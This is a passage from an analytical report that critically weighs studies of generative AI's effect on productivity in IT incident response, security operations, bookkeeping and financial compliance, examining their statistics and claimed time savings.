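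- Device-policy conflicts: two policies may give the same laptop contradictory settings, such as different password requirements, until an administrator fixes them.

The researchers repeated each analysis with different filters or statistical methods. The table shows how many of these repeats gave results significant at the 5% level, and includes the 2024 study for comparison.

| Outcome | Main estimate of the reduction | Range in alternative versions | Alternatives significant at 5% |
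|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve an incident (2024 study) | 30% | 23 to 34% | 3 of 12 |
| Alerts per incident | 23% | 13 to 30% | 0 of 4 |
| Chance that an incident is reopened | 68% | 19 to 74% | 0 of 4 |
| Time to classify a data-loss alert | 18% | 18 to 30% | 1 of 3 |
| Time to resolve a device-policy conflict | 54% | 38 to 56% | 7 of 7 |

Bono and colleagues call all of their results robust, but only the one for device policies clearly is.

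Alerts per incident fell by about 0.7, from an average of roughly 3.2. This is an odd measure of productivity because software groups the alerts into incidents. A company that adjusts its detection rules can change the number without anyone working differently.

The 68% fall in reopened incidents depends on leaving out organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With those included, the reduction is 19% and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Excluding them may be reasonable, since a team that reopens nearly everything is probably using the reopen function for something else. But a stricter cut-off of 60% also made the result non-significant, although the estimate stayed near 70%. Fewer reopenings also don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because an analyst who trusts a wrong summary from Copilot may never look at the incident again, and it would be counted as a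 success.

#### Data-loss alerts

The study of data-loss alerts covered 262,718 alerts at 71 organisations. The 18% saving applies only to true alerts that someone classified in Microsoft's web portal. Converting the coefficients for each combination gives:

| Change in time to classify | In the web portal | Through other software |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | −18.4% | +3.9% |
| False alerts | −0.4% | −0.5% |

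Copilot doesn't help with alerts classified through other software, probably because much of that classification is automatic. It also saves no time on false alerts, which is harder to explain. Bono and colleagues suggest, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that false alerts often share a cause, such as a badly written rule, so an analyst who has understood one can quickly dismiss the rest without help. A company whose alerts are mostly false would save very little time overall.

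"True" here also means that the analyst judged the alert to be true. If Copilot changes those judgments, the alerts counted as true before and after adoption are different kinds of alerts, and comparing their times is misleading.

The paper's alternative estimates for this outcome also seem to contain a conversion mistake. One of them changes only how the researchers calculate the uncertainty, so it should still be 18.4%. But the printed figure is 20.31%, which is the unconverted coefficient, −0.2031. If the highest estimate, 29.78%, has the same problem, the correct figure is about 26%.

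#### Device-policy conflicts

The device-policy study covered 207,804 conflicts at 494 organisations, 267 of which had adopted Copilot. The estimated saving stayed large whether the researchers included shorter conflicts, excluded longer ones or required more cases per organisation. It fell to 38% when they combined each month's data, probably because this gives busy and quiet organisations more equal weight.

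The sample of 207,804 conflicts makes the study look more precise than it is, because conflicts within one organisation tend to have similar causes and the same few people fix them. When the researchers allowed for this, the standard error grew about 21-fold. By a rough calculation, the sample carries about as much information as 460 unrelated conflicts. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, as the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 61%.

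Still, 54% is suspiciously large. The analysis counts every conflict at an organisation that has adopted Copilot, whether or not anyone used Copilot to resolve it. If administrators used it for half of the conflicts and it had no effect on the others, it would have to cut the time for the first half by 79% to produce this average. The measured time also includes periods when nobody is working on the conflict. Copilot can list which devices and settings are in conflict, which could remove a lot of tedious searching. But the laboratory trial with IT administrators found a saving of only about 30%, so something else probably improved at these organisations too.

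### What else changes when a company buys Copilot

In both papers, Microsoft's researchers give the example of a security department that gets a bigger budget and spends some of it on Copilot and the rest on more analysts, other software and training. A difference-in-differences estimate then includes the whole improvement in Copilot's effect. Matching doesn't solve this, because two companies in the same industry with the same number of licences can have very different budgets the following year.

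Changing the filters can't detect this form of selection into adoption, because all seven alternative versions of the device-policy analysis depend on organisations that chose when to adopt Copilot. It would help to know whether adopters and non-adopters were already diverging in the months before adoption, but neither paper reports this.

Even an accurate estimate of Copilot's benefit to the companies that bought it would probably be too high for other companies, because those that expect to gain most are the most likely to buy. Suppose Copilot costs every company $50,000 a year, and is worth $30,000 to the first company, $60,000 to the second and $90,000 to the third. Only the second and third buy it, and their average benefit is $75,000. The average for all three is $60,000, and the benefit to the company that didn't buy it would be only $30,000. Microsoft's researchers make this argument,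 although it weakens the case for selling Copilot to new customers.

Both papers nevertheless conclude that "it is clear that those that adopted Copilot observed a productivity gain". That claim is too strong for most of these outcomes. The best-supported finding is that device-policy conflicts ended much sooner at organisations that had adopted Copilot, and Copilot may have contributed to the difference.

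### Two systems at Meta

Engineers at Meta have also reported much shorter incidents with the help of an agent called Diviner, which investigates failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. According to *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent searches logs and recent changes, tests several possible causes and gives engineers its conclusion with the evidence, but it can't fix anything itself.

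On teams whose experts had written instructions for Diviner on how to investigate their systems, incidents handled with the agent's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, the point at which the harm is under control (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Teams that hadn't written instructions saw a reduction of only 0 to 10%. The comparison is observational, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that staffing, types of incident or the quality of monitoring could explain part of the difference. Writing the instructions may also have taught the engineers something, or shown them where their own procedures were out of date.

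The agent's accuracy is another reason for doubt. It found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. If it saves time only when it points in a useful direction, and all incidents would otherwise take equally long, it would have to shorten the incidents it helps with by 87% to cut the average by 52%. The agent may do better than 60% for the teams that wrote instructions, but mitigation also includes coordination and repairs that a diagnosis can't speed up much.

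Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. A shorter outage benefits Meta and its users, but most of the time saved was apparently time when nobody was working on the incident. If we treat effort as working time, a 15% reduction would let engineers handle about 18% more incidents in the same hours. The headline figure of 52% would imply 108% more, so anyone who used it to plan staffing would greatly overestimate how many incidents engineers could handle.

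Meta also ran a controlled comparison, giving the same Claude model past incidents with and without Diviner's instructions and tools. The full system scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause and finished in 52% less time. This second time saving is in the agent's running time, and no engineers took part.

#### Similar results without generative AI

An older Meta system achieved large reductions without generative AI. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where engineers write their investigation steps as ordinary programs. These run automatically when an alert fires and can use statistical and machine-learning methods to narrow down the cause. At the time of the paper, the team was still working on adding language models. More than 300 teams use the platform, which runs about 50,000 analyses a day.

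Over more than a year, incidents took 20% less time to resolve on average when engineers used DrP. Some teams improved much more. For one team that had written 136 of these programs, the average fell 82%, from 772 hours to 139. The teams chose whether to use DrP, so this evidence has the same weakness as Microsoft's.

Somani and colleagues report that teams with at least ten programs cut their times by 50 to 80%, but their data contain exceptions. A team with 12 programs improved by only 7%. Another with 23 went from 44.3 hours to 28.4, a 36% reduction, although the paper gives it as 56%.

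DrP is a useful comparison for evaluating an AI agent. In both of Meta's systems, the largest improvements came where teams had worked hard to record how they investigate problems. A company that introduces an agent and rewrites its procedures at the same time can't tell from its resolution times how much the agent contributed. The new procedures and some conventional software might have produced much of the benefit without the agent.

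### Reports with weaker comparisons

Other companies have published resolution times but done much less to isolate the effect of AI. *TickIt* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that reads conversations between cloud customers and support staff and passes serious problems to specialists. Problems that the system escalated took 39% less time to repair than those that staff escalated by hand, but the researchers didn't adjust for differences between the two sets of problems. The system's cases may have been quicker to repair only because it picked out obvious failures while staff escalated the confusing ones.

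The same paper estimates that the system saves ten person-days every day, assuming a person needs about a minute to review a ticket. The system handled about 130 tickets a day, so reviewing each one once would take a little over two hours. Saving ten person-days would require someone to review the whole ticket again after nearly every message, which no support team would do by hand.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks. An agent used the team's runbooks (written instructions for handling known problems) to comment on each new ticket. In the second half of the study, it also suggested improvements to the runbooks. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the team resolved incidents faster, but the study had no comparison group and no data from before the team began using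 the agent.

The published weekly figures don't support the conclusion either. Tickets from automatic alarms took an average of 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, while the average for customer tickets rose from 7.8 days to 9.6. The researchers emphasise that times fell during the later weeks of the first phase, but the times for alarm tickets then varied between about one and nine days. There were only 232 tickets in total, and sometimes only one customer ticket in a week, so a few difficult problems can change the averages substantially.

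### An agent in a university security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026), a study at a large university, provides less data but much more detail about how people used the AI tool. Two doctoral students worked as security analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built an agent around the team's routine. The agent looks up each alert in the same systems an analyst would search, then drafts a report. The analyst edits the report, decides what to do and closes the ticket.

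Other analysts could use the agent in the last four months of the fieldwork. The study covers 108 of their tickets, and three people handled 100 of those. Before the analysts had the agent, they estimated how long a ticket took by hand. The researchers compared these estimates with the measured closing times.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with the agent | Estimated minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
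| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15, up to an hour for a new kind of problem |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 for routine tickets, 20 to 30 for complex ones |

The researchers put the saving at 30 to 50%. That is reasonable for analyst A3, but A2's times are compatible with any saving from 1% to 50%. A5's result depends on whether the tickets were routine or complex. If they were routine, A5 took more than twice as long with the agent. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked the ones it handled well. Timing a few dozen tickets before introducing the agent would have given the researchers a much better baseline.

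In the first four weeks, analysts hardly used the agent and didn't want to rely on its text even when it was correct. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages where it had found each fact, so analysts could check a claim at a glance and put the same screenshot in their own report. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent for 48% of the team's tickets. Other changes, including a new report layout, may have contributed to the increase.

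Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. They often had information about the university that the agent lacked. For example, the agent repeatedly gave uncertain assessments of a type of encrypted connection that would look suspicious in many companies but is normal on a network full of students' own devices. The agent also made up a suspicious web address, which the analysts discovered only because one of them asked where it had come from.

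All of the analysts' serious disagreements with the agent were about alerts that it labeled malicious and they considered harmless. The agent labeled 38 alerts harmless, and the analysts accepted its advice to do nothing every time. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often failed to question this kind of verdict when it was wrong. Nobody independently rechecked the 38 alerts, so the study can't show whether the team missed an attack.

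## Accounting and bookkeeping

Few researchers have measured how generative AI affects bookkeeping, although the work should be easier to measure than most office jobs because bookkeepers record every payment with a date, an amount and a category. The main study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), combines a survey of 277 accountants, bookkeeping records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one vendor's software, and a small randomized trial. Only the trial can show that AI caused a difference, but news articles tend to list all the results together.

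### Closing the books

At the end of each month, accountants "close the books", which means completing the month's records and producing financial statements from them. Much of the work consists of:

- Categorising: assigning each transaction to an account in the general ledger, the company's master record. An account here is a category such as rent or travel.
- Recording accruals: entering costs and income that belong to the month although no money has changed hands yet. If a company uses electricity in June and gets the bill in July, the accountant enters an estimated cost for June.
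- Reconciling: checking that the ledger agrees with other records, such as bank statements, and explaining any differences.

*Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, an early summary of Choi and Xie's project, describes software that automates all of these steps. According to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, the software can interpret receipts, invoices and bank statements. It suggests an account for each transaction, with a confidence score that estimates how likely the suggestion is to be right.

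Suppose a bakery pays $4,000 to an equipment supplier. The software suggests the category "repairs" with 60% confidence. The accountant opens the invoice and finds that the bakery bought a new oven, so she records it as equipment and spreads the cost over the years the bakery will use it. If she had accepted the suggestion, the month's reported profit would have been nearly $4,000 too low.

### Where each result comes from

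| Result | Evidence | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients supported per week | Survey | AI users and non-users |
| 8.5 percentage points less of the week spent on data entry | Survey | Extensive AI users and non-users |
| 12% more accounts used in the ledger | Firms' records | AI users and non-users |
| Books closed 7.5 days sooner | Firms' records | AI users and non-users |
| Faster and more accurate categorising | Randomized trial | Accountants assigned by chance |

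Pre-existing differences between those who chose to use AI and those who didn't could explain part or all of the first four results. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their trial's registration that the accounting firms in the study chose to use AI.

It is also unclear how the survey's non-users differed from its users. Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* reports that 38% of the accountants had made AI part of their work. But according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the paper at length, nearly all the respondents used the partner company's software. If so, many non-users may have had AI available and ignored it, and people who ignore a tool probably differ from those who adopt it.

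### More clients per week, but not more clients

A survey covered in Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* asked accountants to describe three consecutive workweeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and the time they spent on each type of task. Accountants who used AI reported supporting 55% more clients per week, but CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes no significant difference in the number of unique clients.

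An accountant can support more clients per week without having more clients. For example, if two accountants have 20 clients each, one might work on the books of 10 in a typical week, while the other uses AI and works on 15 or 16. The second supports about 55% more clients per week. She may be giving them better service, or she may just be switching between them more often.

AI users supported 55% more clients, but they also billed 21% more hours. That works out to roughly 28% more clients per hour billed (1.55 / 1.21), so the extra hours account for a good part of the 55%. Choi and Xie think that AI turned unproductive time into work for clients, but busy accountants also have more reason to try AI. Billable hours are a strange measure of productivity, since an accountant who finishes a client's books in half the time has fewer hours to bill.

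*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports that data entry took up 8.5 percentage points less of the week among extensive AI users, or about 3.5 hours out of 40. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, an article from Stanford's business school, instead describes this as 8.5% less time on routine processing. That would be a much smaller saving, equal to 51 minutes a week for an accountant who spends 10 hours on data entry.

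Data entry can also take up a smaller share of the week without taking fewer hours. An accountant who does 10 hours of data entry in a 40-hour week spends 25% of her time on it. If she adds 8 hours of client work and does the same amount of data entry, the share falls to 21%, a drop about half as large as the reported difference.

Extensive users spent more of their time on client communication and quality assurance, both of which Choi and Xie count as higher-value work. But quality assurance may include checking the AI's output, and one respondent said that AI needs "constant review and validation". Some of the 3.5 hours may therefore have gone into extra work created by using AI.

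### A faster close and a longer list of accounts

The firms' records are better evidence than the survey in one respect, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They show that accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner. The paper gives the average closing time as 7.6 days "in addition to two weeks", or 21.6 days in total, so the saving is about 35%, as the blog post calculates. The percentage is slightly lower if that average already includes AI users.

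As with the time to resolve an IT incident, much of the time to close the books is probably spent waiting, for example for a client to send missing receipts, so we can't work out from the 7.5 days how many hours of work the software saved. Well-organised clients' books also close quickly with or without AI, and a firm may find it easier to introduce new software with those clients.

Accountants with AI also used 12% more accounts to categorise transactions, so a company that would have used 50 accounts would use 56. In Murray's example, AI splits payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals, which can help an owner see where the money goes. Choi and Xie treat the increase as an improvement in financial reporting quality, but the number of accounts doesn't show whether transactions are in the right ones. Software that recorded the same kind of purchase as "supplies" in May and "equipment" in June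 could also increase the count.

### The small trial

Choi and Xie (2024) originally registered their whole project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, as a randomized controlled trial. By April 2025, they had changed the description to a study of the partner company's data and added a separate experiment, partly to deal with selection bias. They planned to assign 100 accountants by coin flip, 50 to work with AI and 50 without it, on tasks that included categorising transactions and reconciling accounts. They call this a "framed field experiment", meaning that the participants are accountants working in accounting software, but they do set tasks instead of their ordinary jobs.

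In a pilot, accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is the study's only causal result on productivity, and it makes the other findings more believable because categorising is a large part of what the software does. But a short test of categorising can't show whether AI helps accountants serve more clients or close the books a week sooner. The planned trial was also small and was still registered as "in development" in April 2025.

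### When the software is unsure

Senior accountants gained more from AI than juniors did, whereas novices gained most in customer support. Seniors tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept its suggestions, even ones it had marked as doubtful. According to the news site CFO Dive, Choi and Xie also suggest that some juniors may have used its suggestions too little.

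Suppose the software categorises 1,000 transactions, 900 with a confidence score of 98% and 100 with a score of 60%. If the scores are accurate, 18 of the first group and 40 of the second are wrong. A senior who carefully checks only the 100 doubtful entries can correct up to 40 of the 58 mistakes, while a junior who accepts everything leaves all 58 in the books.

Senior accountants may have gained more from AI partly because they chose tasks that suit it, and not only because they checked doubtful entries. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising, which is a simple task, and 3% less for accruals, which are more complex. They may also have had different clients.

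The simplest way for a mistake to get past a human reviewer is for the reviewer to see the low score and accept the entry anyway. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, Choi and Xie found that accountants tended to follow the software even when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. Accepting an entry takes one click, while checking it means finding the invoice and perhaps phoning the client.

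The software can also assign high confidence to entries that are wrong. In the example, the senior doesn't review the high-confidence entries, so she misses the 18 mistakes among them. If those entries were 94% accurate instead of 98%, she would miss 54. A company can estimate the actual accuracy by checking a random sample of high-confidence entries each month, which would take little work.

Later checks won't catch many of these mistakes either. A bank reconciliation compares amounts and dates, so an oven purchase recorded as a repair still matches the bank statement. The ledger also balances, so the bakery may not find the mistake until an auditor or tax inspector asks about it. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they were worried about errors in AI-generated reports.

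### What AI gets right without an accountant

Two newer studies tested AI working alone on accounting tasks. They show how many errors a reviewer would have to catch, but they don't directly measure how productive accountants are when they use AI.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine AI models on 160 tasks from the month-end close of ten invented companies. Mercor, a company that tests AI models, built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and planted contradictions in the files. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts.

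Almost every model scored lowest on schedules and accruals. Claude Fable 5 met 51% of the criteria on those tasks and 59% on reconciliation. The experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study used older software less for accruals, which was sensible if that software had the same weakness.

Models scored much higher on *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a test built at the company Modus Audit. The models had to complete 45 workpapers, spreadsheets in which an auditor records what she checked and concluded. The best model passed 69% of the time on a single attempt and passed 20 of the 45 workpapers on all eight attempts. These scores aren't comparable with the bookkeeping score, because the audit templates specified which procedures to perform, while the model had to choose its own method for the bookkeeping tasks.

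The more useful result for an employer is that the model passed 20 of the 45 workpapers on all eight attempts. If it had a 69% chance of passing each workpaper on every attempt, it would pass only about two of them all eight times. It must be reliable on some workpapers and unreliable on others, so an audit firm could work out which ones need the most careful review. All of them would still need to be read, because the graders checked about ten points per workpaper, and Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper that passes may still contain other errors.

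### Auditors, tax preparers and payroll staff

The studies of auditors that have comparison groups measure things other than output. One experiment, *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, found that auditors were more likely to speak up about a problem when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. They were less likely to speak up about an issue that didn't affect the audit. That is a useful improvement in judgment, but the experiment doesn't show whether audits took less time. Gies Business (2026) describes two other experiments, which tested whether auditors relied more or less on AI-supported advice after writing about their own strongest or weakest skills.

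*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (2025) reports that audit offices that adopted AI employed 4.3% more people on average, based on a difference-in-differences comparison with offices that hadn't. Most of the growth was in junior and mid-level auditors, according to a summary from ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants. The researchers think AI let the offices take on more clients, but an office that already expects to grow may hire AI specialists and auditors at the same time. Headcount also doesn't measure how much work each person does. The paper had already won an award in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it is mainly evidence about older kinds of AI.

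Other claims about auditing have no comparison group. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026) describes a survey that asked experienced auditors at a large German firm whether AI improved their efficiency and quality. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports that the accounting firm EY credits AI and other investments for a fall in its audit deficiency rate from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. The rate comes from the US audit regulator's inspections, so it is more objective than a survey. But EY's billion-dollar programme also covered training and moving work between teams, and there is no way to tell which part helped.

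Some of the largest claims come from vendors. TechRadar's *AI tools are proving to be a massive help for financial firms* covers a survey by Xero, which sells accounting software. According to the survey, AI makes tasks about 31% faster and saves each employee around 19 hours a week. Even if "31% faster" means 31% less time, an employee could save 19 hours only on tasks that used to take 61 hours a week. The survey also says employees use AI for an average of three hours a day, or 15 hours over a five-day week. At that speed, 15 hours of work would have taken about 22 hours without AI, a saving of about 7 hours.

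*Individual Tax Preparation Fees and the Effects of Artificial Intelligence Offerings* describes an experiment on how much taxpayers would pay for AI or a human to prepare their taxes. It didn't measure how fast or accurately preparers work with AI. Searches of the preprint site arXiv found no trial of AI with tax preparers or payroll staff. Accounting researchers often publish elsewhere, so such trials may exist.

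The payroll figures found for this report come from a catalogue of AI agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026). According to the catalogue, one agent cut the time taken to resolve errors in payroll runs by 60%, and another cut the time for errors in passing data between systems by 25%. It gives no comparison group for either figure. Even if the 60% figure is right, a clerk who spends two hours a week fixing payroll errors would save at most 72 minutes a week.

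## Compliance and legal work

Like bookkeepers, compliance staff spend much of their time comparing records and writing down what they find. Researchers have built many AI compliance tools, mostly for banks, but have rarely timed anyone using them. The better trials are in law, and they used students as participants.

### One money-laundering alert

Banks must look out for customers who move criminal money. Suppose a bank's software flags a student's account because it received 14 payments from strangers in a week and sent nearly all the money on within hours. The student may be a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to pass money along. An analyst then works through the alert:

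1. Collect the evidence, such as the student's profile, past transactions and earlier alerts.
2. Decide whether there is an innocent explanation. He may have been collecting money for a group holiday.
3. If there is one, close the alert with a note explaining why.
4. If there isn't, write a suspicious activity report for the authorities.

In the United States, a bank's suspicious activity report must explain who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) gives the filing deadline as 30 days after the bank detects the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The paper also cites an estimate from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes.

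AI could shorten the first and last steps most, because they are largely searching, summarising and drafting. The decision in the middle may depend on something that isn't in any file, such as a phone call to the student.

Mistakes have very different consequences. If the analyst wrongly reports the student, the bank may delay his rent money. If she wrongly closes the alert, the criminals keep using the account, the bank risks a fine, and probably nobody looks at the alert again. AI may also invent a detail in a report, which could lead the police to investigate a payment that never happened.

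### Trials with regulators and bank staff

One test with regulators found large gains in speed and accuracy, but only 14 people took part. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, built a system to look for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. It splits a company's disclosures into claims and compares each one with the company's images, videos, patents and job adverts. One manufacturer claimed AI inspection on all 12 production lines, but its own video showed a person checking parts by hand, and it had applied for no AI patents in two years.

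The 14 participants were analysts at two provincial securities bureaus in China. Wen and Guo registered their plan for the test in advance and randomly assigned the analysts to work with their usual tools alone or with the system's reports as well. Analysts with the reports took 43.1% less time per case, enough to review 76% more cases per hour. Their detection rate for misleading companies was 28.3 percentage points higher. Both differences had p-values below 0.001.

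Those p-values are surprisingly low for an experiment with only 14 people. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 people into two groups of seven, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value in a test that relies only on the random assignment is 2 / 3,432, or about 0.0006. The next lowest is above 0.001, so a p-value below 0.001 would require every analyst with the reports to beat every analyst without them. That may have happened. But if the researchers counted each case as a separate observation, they overstated the certainty, because one analyst's cases all reflect the same person's skill and pace.

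Wen and Guo also report that 92.9% of the analysts who got the reports found them useful, which doesn't fit the study's design. That is 13 out of 14, and no smaller group can produce the same percentage, so either everyone used the reports at some point or the figure includes people who didn't have them.

The test also found no significant difference in false accusations, but with 14 people it could easily have missed one. The system most often raised false alarms about young companies with ambitious but sincere plans, and a wrong accusation could ruin such a company's chances of raising money. The evidence reports plausibly helped with the task the system was built for, but the size of the gain is much less certain, and the 43% can't be assumed to apply to compliance work in general or to an ordinary chatbot.

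#### Reading banks' disclosures

*Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) is an even smaller study, done at the US Federal Reserve. Three financial analysts answered questions about large European banks from the banks' public documents. The researchers randomly assigned each question to be answered by hand or with a chatbot that searched the documents. When using the chatbot, analysts had to accept its first answer. At least two weeks later, they returned to these questions and could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions or open the documents themselves.

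| Minutes per question | By hand | With AI, checking allowed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 5.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| Analyst B | 3.9 | 1.8 | 54% |
| Analyst C | 1.9 | 1.2 | 37% |
| All | 4.0 | 1.2 | 70% |

The 70% average is uncertain because the analysts timed themselves and had already seen the questions once by the time they were allowed to check the answers. Analyst C, who knew the most about banking and the least about AI, was the fastest by hand and saved the least time.

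The paper also claims a tenfold speed-up when analysts accepted the first answer. That claim is based on an average of 0.3 minutes per question, which is impossible because the researchers recorded anything under a minute as 0.5. Judging by the figures for each analyst, the average was probably about 0.6 minutes, which would make the speed-up roughly sevenfold.

Accuracy was poor both by hand and with the chatbot. Of the answers found by hand, 53% agreed with those of an earlier research team, compared with 59% of the chatbot's first answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier team had spent much longer on each question and reviewed its answers several times, so the trial compares quick first attempts rather than finished work.

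The Central Bank of Ireland's larger trial provides better evidence on this kind of reading. In that trial, AI cut the time to answer questions about an insurer's report by 34%.

#### Checking customers

The experiment closest to everyday compliance work in a bank comes from a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025). In it, 52 anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in Georgia did five tasks, including investigating a company, tracing its owners and assessing the risk of a new customer. They were randomly assigned to use either a language model or traditional methods.

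The dissertation studies the right kind of participant and task, but its analysis doesn't match the design described in its abstract. The abstract describes two separate groups, while the analysis uses paired tests, which compare two measurements of the same person. If everyone worked under both conditions, the order matters because people get faster with practice. If they didn't, the tests wrongly paired measurements from different people. Either way, the results need a clearer account of the design before a bank relies on them.

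### Better alerts, untimed analysts

A compliance team can also save time if its software raises fewer false alarms. The Singaporean bank OCBC tried this with three analysts for a month. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the share of alerts that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89% under the new system. Monthly alerts also rose, from 211 to 302. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from 129, and about 33 false alarms, down from 82.

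Generative AI contributed little to this result. A conventional machine-learning model chose the alerts, using 280 features of each customer's account and behaviour. A language model then turned the main reasons for each alert into a short written explanation. Analysts said these explanations made alerts easier to assess, but Zhang and colleagues didn't time the analysts or compare alerts with and without explanations.

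The explanations may even have inflated the 89%, which is based on decisions analysts made after reading a list of red flags about a customer. They had to decide whether the customer was a mule. The three language models the researchers tested also made mistakes in their explanations, occasionally overstating a factor's weight tenfold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may influence analysts. The bank could measure this influence by hiding the explanations for a random half of alerts.

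#### Sanctions screening

Banks are not allowed to serve people or companies on government sanctions lists, so their software compares customers' names and addresses with the lists. The software has to tolerate small differences, which causes false alarms. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is probably the listed "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." probably isn't.

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared language models with ordinary name-matching methods on 2,756 pairs of names. On average, the language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best ordinary method and found 11% more of the true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower. Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain pairs, which cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

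If that held in practice, a team with 1,000 false alarms a day would have 80 left. But the researchers built the test pairs with the help of another language model, and half of the pairs were true matches, a much higher share than a bank would normally see. They left out the names of individuals, which people often spell in several ways when converting them from another alphabet. All the entries came from ten countries, including France, Australia and the United States. No analysts took part, and Allen and Hatfield note that they didn't measure the time saved on manual reviews.

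Other studies test software without timing the staff who would use it. *AMLBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents working on their own trace stolen cryptocurrency, in one case through about 2.62 million transfer records. Such tests can show whether an agent is worth trying, but an analyst still has to decide whether to believe its answer.

### How a rating became a 61% time saving

Naik and colleagues built Co-Investigator AI to draft suspicious activity reports. Several agents classify the suspected crime, gather evidence, write the draft and check it, and an investigator then edits the result. In their conclusion, the researchers report a time saving of "around 61%", but they didn't time anyone in their evaluation, which had no control group.

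Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the average efficiency rating, 3.06, by 5 to get 61%. By this method, even a draft with the lowest rating would count as saving 20% of an investigator's time. A rating of 3.06 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the investigators seem to have been lukewarm. The claim that drafts were 70% complete comes from the same calculation, with an average rating of 3.52.

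The paper's account of an earlier attempt is more useful because it compares the time saved on writing with the time added by checking. The researchers first gave raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were good for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects or a long transaction history, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts cancelled out the time saved. The paper gives no times for this either, and the models are now far out of date.

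### Which compliance tasks have a trial

| Task | Main evidence | Compared staff with and without AI? | Measured staff time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading financial firms' reports | Irish central bank trial | Yes | Yes, self-timed |
| Spotting misleading company claims | Wen and Guo | Yes, 14 people | Yes |
| Checking bank customers | Bagashvili | Yes, but the design is unclear | Yes |
| Clearing money-laundering alerts | Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
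| Writing suspicious activity reports | Naik and colleagues | No | No |
| Screening for sanctions | Allen and Hatfield | No | No |

No randomized trial seems to have timed staff on any of the last three tasks, although banks do them constantly. The evidence on data-loss alerts is observational.

The evidence on reviewing internal policies is also limited. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a pilot at a large global bank in which AI assessed financial controls and rewrote procedures from a collection of 30,000. The bank was still grading the control assessments, judged the rewriting against an estimated baseline, and had not recorded sample sizes. None of these studies covers privacy requests, in which people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, or the regular returns companies send to regulators.

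Companies that sell AI projects quote much larger numbers. *Transforming the enhanced due diligence process with AI*, by the consultancy Elixirr, claims an 88% cut in the time to generate a report on a high-risk customer at an American bank. It puts the model's accuracy at 94%, rising to 100% "when combined with a human". Someone therefore has to find the model's errors, and the 88% figure may not include the time that takes. BCG, another consultancy, writes that banks are aiming to cut the cost of customer checks by up to 50%.

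Even academic overviews can overstate the evidence. In *Generative AI in Financial Institution*, Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025) write that generative AI is "delivering measurable value" in risk and compliance. Their compliance examples, such as Citigroup's work on summarising regulations, describe what banks are building but include no measurements of staff time.

### Law students with two kinds of AI

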